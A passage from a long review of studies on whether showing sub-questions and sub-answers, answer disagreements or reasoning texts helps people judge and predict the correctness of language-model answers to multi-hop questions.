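A wrong sub-answer is equally strong evidence of a wrong final answer in both rows, since wrong sub-answers are 2.4 times as common with wrong final answers as with right ones. But what a reader should do about it depends on how many answers are wrong overall. When only 9% are wrong, an answer with a wrong sub-answer is still right about four times out of five. Rejecting all such answers would discard 92 right ones to avoid 21 wrong ones, so it would be more sensible to check them. When half of the answers are wrong, rejecting those with wrong sub-answers would usually be correct. Xie and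 colleagues' user experiments resemble the bottom row, because the researchers chose 50 questions that T5 had answered correctly and 50 that it had not.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows the sub-answer is wrong. Someone who has never heard of Neil Bush won't know that "Ken Leonard" is wrong unless the other sub-question or the passage reveals the mistake. The calculation also assumes that the two percentages stay the same when the share of wrong answers changes, but a harder set of questions could produce more wrong sub-answers even when the final answer is right.

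The formula gives both sub-questions equal weight, although Tang and colleagues' counts suggest that a mistake in the second is far more serious. It also assumes that the "combined" accuracy reported by Xie and colleagues is the share of individual sub-answers that were right. If it is the share of questions with both sub-answers right, the results apply to a display with at least one wrong sub-answer. Applying the formula twice for two wrong sub-answers would probably exaggerate the risk, because a system that misreads a passage may get both wrong for the same reason. The 64.41% comes from only 59 questions, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

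### Comparing two final answers

A reader who can't recognise a wrong sub-answer may still notice that two final answers differ. Madhwal and colleagues tested whether such disagreements reveal errors. They compared a model's direct answer with the answer it reached through a fixed, hand-checked decomposition. They used nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets, and the models answered from memory.

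The models answered the sub-questions in each decomposition in two ways. In one, the model received all the sub-questions in a single prompt and answered them in order. In the other, it received each sub-question in a separate prompt, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question, much as in factored decomposition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models tested, also judged whether answers were correct and whether two answers meant the same thing.

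The decomposition often made smaller models more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B answered 31.7% of Bamboogle questions correctly when asked directly and 58.5% when it received all the sub-questions in one prompt, but it improved by only about one point on HotpotQA. The most capable models gained little on any dataset. With the single prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +3.2 points across the six datasets. With separate prompts, it fell on five of them, by up to 7.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash showed a similar mix of small gains and losses. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that such models carry out the necessary steps without being shown them.

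The direct answer and the answer reached through decomposition still differed often enough to be informative. When asked directly when work began on the world's second-longest road tunnel, GPT-5.1 answered 2002. Through the decomposition, it identified the Yamate Tunnel and gave the correct year, 1992. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly when asked directly when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, but through the decomposition it named the wrong artist and gave that man's date of birth.

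Madhwal and colleagues turned this into a rule, disagreement-based abstention, under which the model answers "I don't know" whenever the two answers differ. They scored the rule by how well it detected wrong direct answers. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 19 of the 123 Bamboogle questions incorrectly when asked directly. The reported scores for the single-prompt version imply that its two answers differed on 14 questions and that the direct answer was wrong on 12 of them. The rule therefore caught 12 of the 19 errors (63% recall), and 12 of its 14 abstentions were correct (86% precision).

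F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the word-overlap score used for answers. AUROC is the chance that a method treats a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, with ties counted as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. The main competing method is to ask the model whether it is sure of its answer and reject the answer if the reply is no. The table gives both scores for GPT-5.1, along with the F1 score from rejecting every answer, which is calculated here from the model's accuracy.

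| Dataset | Direct answers right | Rejecting everything (F1) | "Are you sure?" (F1 / AUROC) | Disagreement, single prompt (F1 / AUROC) | Disagreement, separate prompts (F1 / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6% | 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
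| FRAMES | 72.4% | 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 |

Disagreement did better than asking "Are you sure?" on every dataset except CRAG, though only slightly on Mintaka. Across the three models that Madhwal and colleagues discuss in detail, it had the higher F1 score in 17 of 18 comparisons. It also had higher F1 scores than giving the model worked examples of when to say "I don't know", except on CRAG, where the examples did better with GPT-5.1 and slightly better with Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the advantage came from catching more errors. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B expressed doubt about 37% of its wrong answers, while disagreement flagged 90% of them.

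F1 can be high for weaker models because most of their answers are wrong. Qwen3-8B answered only 11.6% of the FRAMES questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have scored 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 reached using disagreement. AUROC is a better guide for such models. By that measure, disagreement was useful for all three models but not close to perfect, with a score of 0.74 for Qwen3-8B.

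The single-prompt version of the method used 5.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for asking "Are you sure?" A product that already displays sub-answers would use some of these extra tokens anyway. If a product added the check only to find errors, its developers would have to decide whether the errors it found justified the extra tokens.

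It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from decomposing the question and how much from asking again. Madhwal and colleagues compared their rule with self-consistency, in which a model answers the same direct question several times and the user trusts answers that recur. Self-consistency missed most errors when they required at least four of seven answers to agree, but did much better when they chose the best threshold afterwards. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the most capable models included in that comparison, self-consistency then had a higher average F1 than the single-prompt version of their disagreement rule (0.67 against 0.61), and its AUROC was also higher (0.76 against 0.73). Decomposition still did better for the three smaller models.

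### Errors that agreement hides

The check misses a wrong answer if the model gives it both with and without the decomposition. Madhwal and colleagues use this to explain the exception on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often repeated its mistakes. Disagreement in the single-prompt version caught only 40% of its wrong answers there. Asking "Are you sure?" could catch some of the others, because a model may repeat an answer and still express doubt about it. Abstaining when either method flagged an answer gave an F1 score of 0.75, higher than either method alone.

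Users also can't tell from a disagreement what the right answer is. In the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues analysed for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong about 67% of the time. For GPT-5.1, only the decomposed answer was right in 15% of cases, and only the direct answer in 18%. A user who saw the two answers differ would have good reason to doubt the direct one, which was wrong in 82% of these cases. But switching to the decomposed answer would have lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

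Madhwal and colleagues attribute the cases with two wrong answers to missing knowledge, which decomposition cannot supply. This is plausible when a model answers from memory, since a model that has to guess may well guess differently each time. When the model has a passage to read, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the missing fact would be available, so the proportions could be quite different.

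The paper's "reliability multiplier" takes the questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, and divides the number on which the decomposed answer agreed by the number on which it differed. The highest value is 50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Mintaka dataset. Because the calculation leaves out wrong direct answers, the multiplier doesn't measure error detection, and a value of 50 doesn't mean that an answer is 50 times more likely to be right when the two methods agree.

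Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and in each the decomposed answer agrees with 78 of those 80. Both have a multiplier of 39, even if disagreement detects errors much better in one than in the other. If the first system also gives the same answer twice on all 20 of its errors, disagreement catches none of them, and the only two warnings are about right answers. If the second gives different answers on all 20, every error is caught, and 20 of the 22 warnings are justified. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, the rule caught only 30% of the wrong answers, despite the multiplier of 50.

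These results also depend on decompositions that people had checked. With machine-made ones, some disagreements would come from a faulty sub-question rather than the model's lack of knowledge, so disagreement would be a less reliable warning. OpenAI and Google have also since released successors to GPT-5.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models. If newer models mostly repeat their errors under both methods, as GPT-5.1 did on CRAG, comparing the two answers will expose fewer of those errors.

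## Whether users can predict a correct answer from sub-answers

Users don't know in advance which sub-answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues tested whether sub-answers help them anyway by showing people T5's output in five displays and asking them to judge whether T5's answer was right.

### Five displays

They recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and had passed a qualification question. The participants judged 100 HotpotQA questions, half of which T5 had answered correctly, so guessing or always saying yes would have scored about 50%.

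In one example from the study, T5 was asked how close to Louisville Randal Malone was born and answered "107 mi southwest". It answered the first sub-question, where he was born, with "Owensboro, Kentucky", and the second, how close Owensboro is to Louisville, with "107 mi". Participants who saw only the question and the final answer had little basis for judging the answer unless they already knew something about Malone. With the sub-answers, participants could see which town T5 had named and that it gave the same distance when the question mentioned that town.

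The researchers used a Latin square, a design that rotates conditions so that every participant tries each one. They divided the questions into five sets of 20 and the participants into five groups of ten. Each group saw a different set under each of the five displays, and across the groups, every set appeared under every display. Each person therefore judged 100 questions, 20 per display, and saw none twice, so nobody could remember an answer from an earlier display. The rotation also prevented a display from scoring well just because it had easier questions or better-informed participants.

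| Shown with the question | Accuracy | Said yes when T5 was right | Said yes when T5 was wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 58.17% | 83.48% | 67% |
| Answer and sub-questions | 56.57% | 79.32% | 66% |
| Answer, sub-questions and sub-answers | 63.50% | 82.12% | 55% |
| Sub-questions and sub-answers | 53.07% | 76.88% | 71% |
| Passage, sub-questions and sub-answers | 57.00% | 80.37% | 66% |

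Users judged whether an answer was correct more accurately when they saw the full explanation (the answer, sub-questions and sub-answers) than when they saw any of the other four displays, and each difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. The full explanation raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over the answer alone, or about one extra correct judgment in every 20. Sub-questions without sub-answers did not help.

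Participants often disagreed with one another about the same display. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Participants said yes about 73% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on about 60% of the questions. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to agreement on about 70%.

### Where the improvement came from

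Xie and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers people accepted, but we can estimate it from their figures. Half of T5's answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted (the recall) and the share of wrong answers that they rejected. The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore twice the accuracy, minus the recall.

- Answer only: 2 × 58.17 − 83.48 = 32.86% rejected, so about 67% accepted
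- Full explanation: 2 × 63.50 − 82.12 = 44.88% rejected, so about 55% accepted

This calculation uses averages over participants, which may not be exactly consistent with each other. Starting instead from the reported precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) gives 67% and 53%, so the result doesn't depend much on the method.

Out of 100 questions, a typical participant who saw only the answers would accept about 42 of the 50 right answers and 34 of the 50 wrong ones. With the full explanation, the participant would accept about 41 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The sub-answers made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, since they accepted almost as many right answers. However, they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

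The sub-answers may not have let participants predict much more accurately. Across all 676 questions with silver decompositions, T5's sub-answers were only about 21 points more accurate when its final answer was right than when it was wrong. Someone who knew whether one sub-answer was right, and accepted or rejected the final answer on that basis alone, would score about 60% on a set where half the final answers are wrong. Participants scored slightly higher without being certain about any sub-answer, presumably because they could also use their own knowledge and check whether the steps fitted together.

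### Comparing the sub-answers with the answer

Accuracy fell to 53.07% when participants saw the sub-answers but not the final answer. A natural explanation is that people spot errors by noticing when the final answer doesn't match the sub-answers. The second sub-answer normally reveals T5's final answer, but a reader who sees only "Neil Bush" and "Barbara Bush" cannot know that T5 answered the original question with "Laura Bush".

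The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it. A final answer can also look implausible by itself, for example when the question asks for a person and the answer is a place. Seeing only the answer raised accuracy about 8 points above guessing, and seeing only the sub-questions and sub-answers raised it about 3 points. If those two benefits added up, participants who saw both would have scored about 61%. They scored 63.50%, a difference that could be due to chance. A better test would be whether the improvement was concentrated on questions where the final answer and the second sub-answer differed.

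The results for the passage are even harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues conclude that the passage did not significantly affect people's predictions, which were 57.00% accurate with it and 53.07% accurate without it. But neither display included T5's answer, so even if participants worked out the correct answer from the passage, they had to guess whether T5 had found it too.

No display showed both the passage and T5's answer, with or without sub-answers, so participants couldn't check one against the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether sub-answers help readers who have the source text, for example by directing them to the right sentence. Users of search-based systems often have that text.

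The researchers suggest that people could use sub-answers to diagnose a system's errors without doing the multi-hop reading themselves. At 63.50% accuracy, more than a third of the judgments were wrong, so relying on sub-answers would be a poor substitute for reading the passage when errors matter. Sub-answers might still help people decide which answers to check first.

### Sub-questions from automatic decomposers

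The main experiment used the silver decompositions, the best available. A second experiment tested sub-questions from three automatic decomposers, with T5 again supplying the sub-answers. Thirty new participants judged 60 of the original 100 questions and always saw T5's final answer. T5 had answered half of these 60 wrongly. The design was again a Latin square, with three groups and three sets of 20 questions. Agreement was slightly higher than in the main experiment (a kappa of 0.29).

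| Source of sub-questions | Accuracy | Said yes when T5 was right | Said yes when T5 was wrong (calculated) | Average rank for informativeness (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (from the first experiment) | 63.50% | 82.12% | 55% | 1.9 |
| ModularQA | 58.33% | 69.22% | 53% | 2.0 |
| DecompRC | 57.67% | 64.61% | 49% | 3.3 |
| ONUS | 53.11% | 54.13% | 48% | 2.8 |

People did significantly worse with ONUS than with the other two automatic decomposers, which did not differ significantly from each other. The comparison among these three is sound because the same people judged the same questions.

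The weaker decomposers mainly led participants to accept fewer right answers. Participants accepted 82% of right answers with silver sub-questions but only 54% with those from ONUS, while their acceptance of wrong answers changed much less. These estimates are rougher than those for the first experiment, and working from precision puts the three automatic decomposers between 43% and 48%. With ONUS, participants accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. They probably blamed T5 for confusing sub-questions or strange sub-answers, even when its final answer was correct.

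The silver row is less comparable because Xie and colleagues copied it from the first experiment, which had different participants and used all 100 questions instead of 60. In their test, silver was better than each automatic decomposer at the 5% level, but some of that difference could be due to the people or the questions.

The same problem affects a more important comparison, between showing users sub-questions and showing them only the answer. People who saw only the answer in the first experiment scored 58.17%, practically the same as those who saw sub-questions from ModularQA or DecompRC in the second. Taken at face value, these results mean that the automatic decomposers of the time did not help users, and that ONUS made their judgments worse. But the second experiment had no answer-only display, so nobody can check this with the same people and questions.

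### Explanations people prefer

People in the separate ranking study ranked ModularQA a close second to silver and preferred ONUS to DecompRC on all three criteria. For example, they ranked ONUS last for informativeness 27% of the time, about half as often as DecompRC. But participants in the second experiment predicted T5's correctness 4.6 points better with DecompRC than with ONUS.

The two groups had different tasks, which probably explains some of this. The people doing the ranking were told to ignore whether the answers were correct and to count an explanation as informative if it helped them understand the original question. An explanation can do that without hinting that the answer is wrong. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, which asks where a congressman got his business degree, at least three of the four versions have the same two sub-answers and differ only in wording.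 People could still rank those versions, but the sub-answers gave no reason to judge the final answer differently from one version to another.

Khot and colleagues had earlier compared ModularQA with DecompRC on 155 questions for which both systems produced sub-questions, asking five crowd workers about each question. A majority of the workers trusted ModularQA's answer more on 105 questions (67%), understood its explanation better on 121 (78%) and preferred its explanation overall on 106 (68%).

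This trust did not reflect a comparable difference in accuracy. The 155 questions came from a set of 253 on which the two systems' F1 scores were within two points of each other. On HotpotQA questions in general, DecompRC was more accurate, with an F1 score of 70.3 against ModularQA's 61.8. ModularQA writes more natural English, which helps readers, and the workers may have trusted it more just for that reason. The study did not test whether they trusted ModularQA's right answers more than its wrong ones.

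In the later prediction experiment, people judged answers about equally well with either decomposer, with ModularQA ahead of DecompRC by less than one percentage point. The displays differed from those in the earlier study because T5 now answered both sets of sub-questions, but someone choosing a decomposer based on the ratings would still have expected a clear difference.

### From the experiment to a working system

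The silver sub-questions contain information that a real system would not have. Khot and colleagues generated them using the correct final answer as a hint, along with a likely intermediate answer taken from the relevant paragraphs. They kept a sub-question only if their reading model answered it as expected. As a result, the second sub-question about Ignite! Learning names Neil Bush even if T5 answered the first with "Ken Leonard", which reveals T5's mistake.

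Some of the improvement in the first experiment may therefore come from the correct names in the sub-questions rather than from T5's sub-answers. An experiment could separate the two effects by replacing those names with T5's own sub-answers.

The share of wrong answers was also artificial. T5 got only 59 of the 676 questions wrong, and the study used 50 of those. If T5 made errors at its usual rate of about 9%, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the results for 1,000 answers would be roughly as follows.

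| | Wrong answers rejected (of 87) | Right answers rejected (of 913) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29 | 151 | 79% |
| Full explanation | 39 | 163 | 79% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 91% |

The full explanation would help people catch about ten more wrong answers, but they would reject about twelve more right ones. The second number is very uncertain because the experiment found no clear change in how people treated right answers. People would make the most correct judgments by ignoring the explanation and accepting every answer. The explanation could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than an unnecessary check. People who saw so few errors would probably also accept more answers than the participants did. The instructions that Xie and colleagues print don't mention that half of the answers were wrong.

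The system, T5-base, was also unusual. It has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained it on HotpotQA and gave it the two correct source paragraphs for each question. Its errors were mostly failures to read or combine text it already had. A system that searches for its own documents can also retrieve the wrong one. Its sub-answers may then all agree with each other and still be wrong about the person or event in question, which would leave users fewer contradictions to notice.

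Two of these conditions, the silver sub-questions and the high share of errors, probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in practice. The researchers said that their results could not be fully achieved in real applications until decomposers improved. Progress since 2022 could increase the benefit, because a prompted language model can now write much clearer sub-questions than ONUS or DecompRC. It is not known how much of the 5.3-point gain would remain with a current system.

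### Predictions with other explanations

Experiments with explanations other than sub-questions have also found small or inconsistent benefits. Their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with those above because the type of explanation and the task vary.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked 280 crowd workers to predict how a system would answer questions about images. Some predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 practice images and 50 test images.

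Some workers saw maps of the parts of the image that influenced the system, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers. None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference. Telling workers during practice how the system had actually done raised their accuracy at predicting its failures by 13 percentage points, and at predicting its exact answers from 21% to 51%. They learned, for example, that the system was bad at detailed counting and usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining.

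As far as the published procedure shows, the participants who judged T5's answers got no such practice. They may have had little idea of what kinds of mistakes T5 makes and had to judge each display by itself. A test with feedback could show whether sub-answers still help people who know what mistakes the system tends to make, and whether seeing sub-answers helps people learn this faster.

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) later did find a benefit from explanations in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. Over 10,513 trials, 90 people predicted whether a system would answer questions about images correctly. The explanations included highlighted regions of the image, outlined objects and short texts. People who saw them made better predictions overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. Nearly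 all of the gain in the 2022 experiment also came from rejecting wrong answers.

The evidence from the visual questions is weaker than the number of trials suggests. Each group had only 15 people, and the researchers used a standard test that assumes independent observations, even though the same people contributed multiple trials. This can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

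Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. People apparently found an explanation helpful when it persuaded them that the system would succeed, whether or not it did. The group that saw every type of explanation did no better than the others, and in interviews some participants said there was too much information or the explanations conflicted.

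Hase and Bansal reached a similar conclusion about ratings in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They tested five explanation methods on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They ran 39 tests with trained undergraduates. Only two results showed a clear benefit. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, improved accuracy on the income task by about 11 points. Comparing an input with a typical example improved predictions about edited inputs by about 10 points.

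The margins of error were around 9 points in both cases, so other methods could have had benefits too small for the study to detect. On the film reviews, an explanation rated 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is too wide to rule out a relationship, but it doesn't support choosing explanations by asking people how good they are.

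The T5 experiment met some of that study's standards. It compared explanations with a display that had none, included equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and required a judgment on every question. But it always explained the same answer that people were judging, so it could test only whether an explanation helps people judge that answer. It did not test whether people who had read 20 explanations were better at predicting how T5 would handle a new question without one. An improvement there would be stronger evidence that they had learned something lasting about the system.

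### Studies since 2022

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no replication of the T5 experiment and no later study that showed people sub-questions and sub-answers and asked them to judge the final answer, although such a study may exist elsewhere.

The closest recent study tested ordinary reasoning text rather than sub-answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers to the 40 problems were correct. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. Their judgments were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it.

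That is 127 correct judgments out of 152 without justifications and 123 out of 152 with them, so the decrease could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the students were already accurate without justifications. They had passed a mathematics test and could often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, so they learned little from the justification that they could not work out. Among the language models that judged the same problems without first reasoning about them, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues infer that justifications help most when they provide something the judge would not otherwise have. The people who judged T5's answers were in that position, since most could not have known where Randal Malone was born.

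The study also suggests that better systems may not make errors easier to spot. When language models judged answers from seven systems, the justifications from the more accurate systems tended to be less helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference was mostly on wrong answers. The researchers also tracked two smaller models through training and found that their justifications became less helpful in a similar way after a stage that teaches a model to write responses people prefer. They suggest that this stage makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing. Sub-answers are shorter and less fluent than a full justification, so they may be less prone to this, but no one seems to have compared the two.

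*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used StrategyQA, the dataset with the question about Aristotle's laptop. Hong and Roth showed participants a question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question, rather than give their own. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. They report that the model's explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. For the language models, the average gain was about 30 points with a weaker judge and 15 with a stronger one, which again suggests that explanations help more when the predictor is less capable.

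People's predictions could improve because they learned about the subject rather than the system. Hong and Roth tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), using a language model as the judge. The judge was given a passage, a question and a system's answer, and had to predict that system's answer to another question about the same passage. Adding Llama 3's chain of thought improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of two other systems' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would have helped with any system, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

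T5's sub-answers may also have helped participants by giving them extra facts. "Owensboro, Kentucky", for example, is a fact about Malone that might have been just as useful from another system or an encyclopaedia. A future experiment could test this by showing some participants sub-answers from a different model. If they judged T5's answers as well as participants who saw T5's own sub-answers, the benefit would have come from the extra facts, not from seeing how T5 handled the sub-questions.

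Running that experiment with language models in place of people would be faster and cheaper, but a model could score well because it can do the task itself, even if the explanations didn't help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models predicting another model's classifications scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour.

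## What readers infer about how the answer was produced

Participants could judge T5's answers well without knowing how T5 had reached them. But a reader who sees "Neil Bush" and "Barbara Bush" may also infer that the system found the son first and used his name to find the mother. The most direct evidence on such inferences comes from a different display, the long reasoning texts that models write before they answer.

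Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that these texts do not faithfully explain a model's reasoning when people read them as ordinary English. They draw partly on an experiment that three of them ran earlier that year, in which 80 people tried to identify which sentences had influenced a later one.

### Finding the influential sentence

The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The researchers chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. To find these links, they deleted one sentence, kept the rest of the text up to a later target sentence, and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most likely next word and ran on the same hardware, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language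 model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and in its role in the solution. If the two differed enough, the deleted sentence counted as influential.

In each of the 50 questions, participants saw the text up to the target and four earlier sentences to choose from, only one of which was influential. They read in the instructions that removing the influential sentence would change the target, and they also saw how the changed target would begin.

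On average, participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48%. Scientific or technical background, education, frequency of AI use, familiarity with reasoning texts and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than chance. With Qwen's texts, they seem to have been drawn to sentences whose deletion changed little.

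Pooling the participants' answers did not help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. This majority choice was probably right on ten of those questions (40%), compared with about six expected from guessing. The paper's introduction and results give the 40% figure, but its abstract gives 42%, which doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 25.

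In an example about sprints, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It contains no numbers or facts about the sprints, so a reader looking for the premises of the next step would probably skip it.

In another example, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. DeepSeek-R1 works out that a pair costs $8 and that eight pairs cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model continued with "Therefore, the total cost should be". Participants most often chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price of $3. That sentence helps explain where the $64 came from, but the $64 was already in the text, and deleting the opening words affected only whether the model stopped to check it.

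### What a deletion can detect

The glasses example suggests an objection to the whole method, that deleting a sentence may change the wording or order of what follows without removing a reason for the answer. In a problem about a dance class, the model needs 25% of 16. It divides 16 by 4 after writing "Let me calculate 25% of 16", but starts to multiply by 0.25 if that sentence is deleted, and both methods give 4. Participants most often chose the influential sentence in this problem, so even a correct choice need not identify a reason for the answer.

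At other times, the method's result matches what a reader would expect. The researchers deleted an earlier sentence from the same solution, which stated that 20 − 4 = 16 students remained. The model then generated a question about who the remaining students were. Most participants who agreed on an answer correctly chose this sentence.

Deletion can also miss a reason if the text repeats it. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get the number in Charleston. Participants most often chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the calculation needs. But the text repeats this fact immediately before the target, so the model still had it when the earlier sentence was deleted. The deletion test identified "Seattle has 20 sheep" as the influential sentence, so the participants' choice counted as wrong.

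The researchers defend the test by arguing that people can't understand the model's process from its text unless they can recognise which sentences influence others. Someone who thinks the discount calculation prompted the "Wait" is wrong about what produced it. On this view, the odd examples are part of the finding, because they show that models use language effectively but that their sentences depend on each other in ways a human reader would not expect.

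This is a good defence if "the process" means how each sentence led to the next, but it is less convincing if the reader only wants to know why the model answered $64. That reader could misjudge every conversational phrase and still be right that the total came from eight pairs at $8 each. So the 29% shows that people are bad at predicting how a deletion will affect a later sentence, but not that they misunderstand the arithmetic.

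Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure closer to that reader's question. They stop the reasoning after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original final answer. A step matters if including it clearly changes how often this happens. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences each suggest that there may be a mistake. One made no difference, while the other, about the coordinates of a particular point, raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

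They also found that fewer solutions contained such a step on easy datasets, including GSM8K. Many of the influential sentences in the 2025 experiment may therefore have had little effect on the answer, although Du and colleagues based this comparison on smaller models. They asked language models, not people, to pick out the important steps. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the solution's answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

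Some of the missing information may not be in the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model's internal state contains more information about which steps matter than the written steps do. If so, even a careful reader could recover only part of the process from the text.

### Predicting answers to related questions

A reader's beliefs about how a model produced an answer should also lead to predictions about its other answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) test explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but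 its explanation has misled the reader about how it decides.

In their procedure, a language model reads the explanation and writes related questions. People then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, using their own general knowledge where the explanation is silent. Questions without an implied answer are left out of the score, and the rest give two measures:

- Precision = implied answers that match the model's actual answers ÷ all implied answers
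- Generality = 1 − the average similarity between the questions that have an implied answer

An explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question can therefore be precise but not general.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was not substantially higher for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written afterwards, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The first explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong second answer.

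The measure only partly captures beliefs about process. Chen and colleagues describe an explanation that compares the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Their annotators disagreed about whether it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" It suggests a method but doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Similarly, a reader of the Ignite! Learning display could learn that the system finds a founder and then his mother, without knowing whom it would name for another company. The reader's belief about the process might be correct, but this test would not count it.

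Chen and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanations, so people may have been able to guess some of the 80% anyway. Hong and Roth later included one in their study of GPT-4's answers to StrategyQA questions. Their 28 participants correctly predicted 61.4% of its answers to related questions without an explanation and 63.4% with one. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

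The participants' written comments help explain this. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question, but could mislead when they supplied a persuasive detail that didn't. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

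The benefit also depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions. They suggest that testing explanations this way may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Multi-hop questions need both skill and knowledge, because a system has to know or find each fact and combine the facts.

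*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models using five language models as predictors, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations did not help any of the predictors. Explanations from versions of the Qwen models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made specific claims about what would change the answer and were often wrong. None of the predictors was a person, so the result only suggests that confident explanations might mislead users.

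### Links that readers can see

Sub-questions could make it easier to see how the steps toward an answer depend on each other. In the 2025 experiment, participants had to work out for themselves which sentences depended on which. The sub-question "Who is Neil Bush's mother?" contains the answer to the previous one, so the reader can see why it comes second. A display of sub-questions would also leave out sentences like "Okay, let's see."

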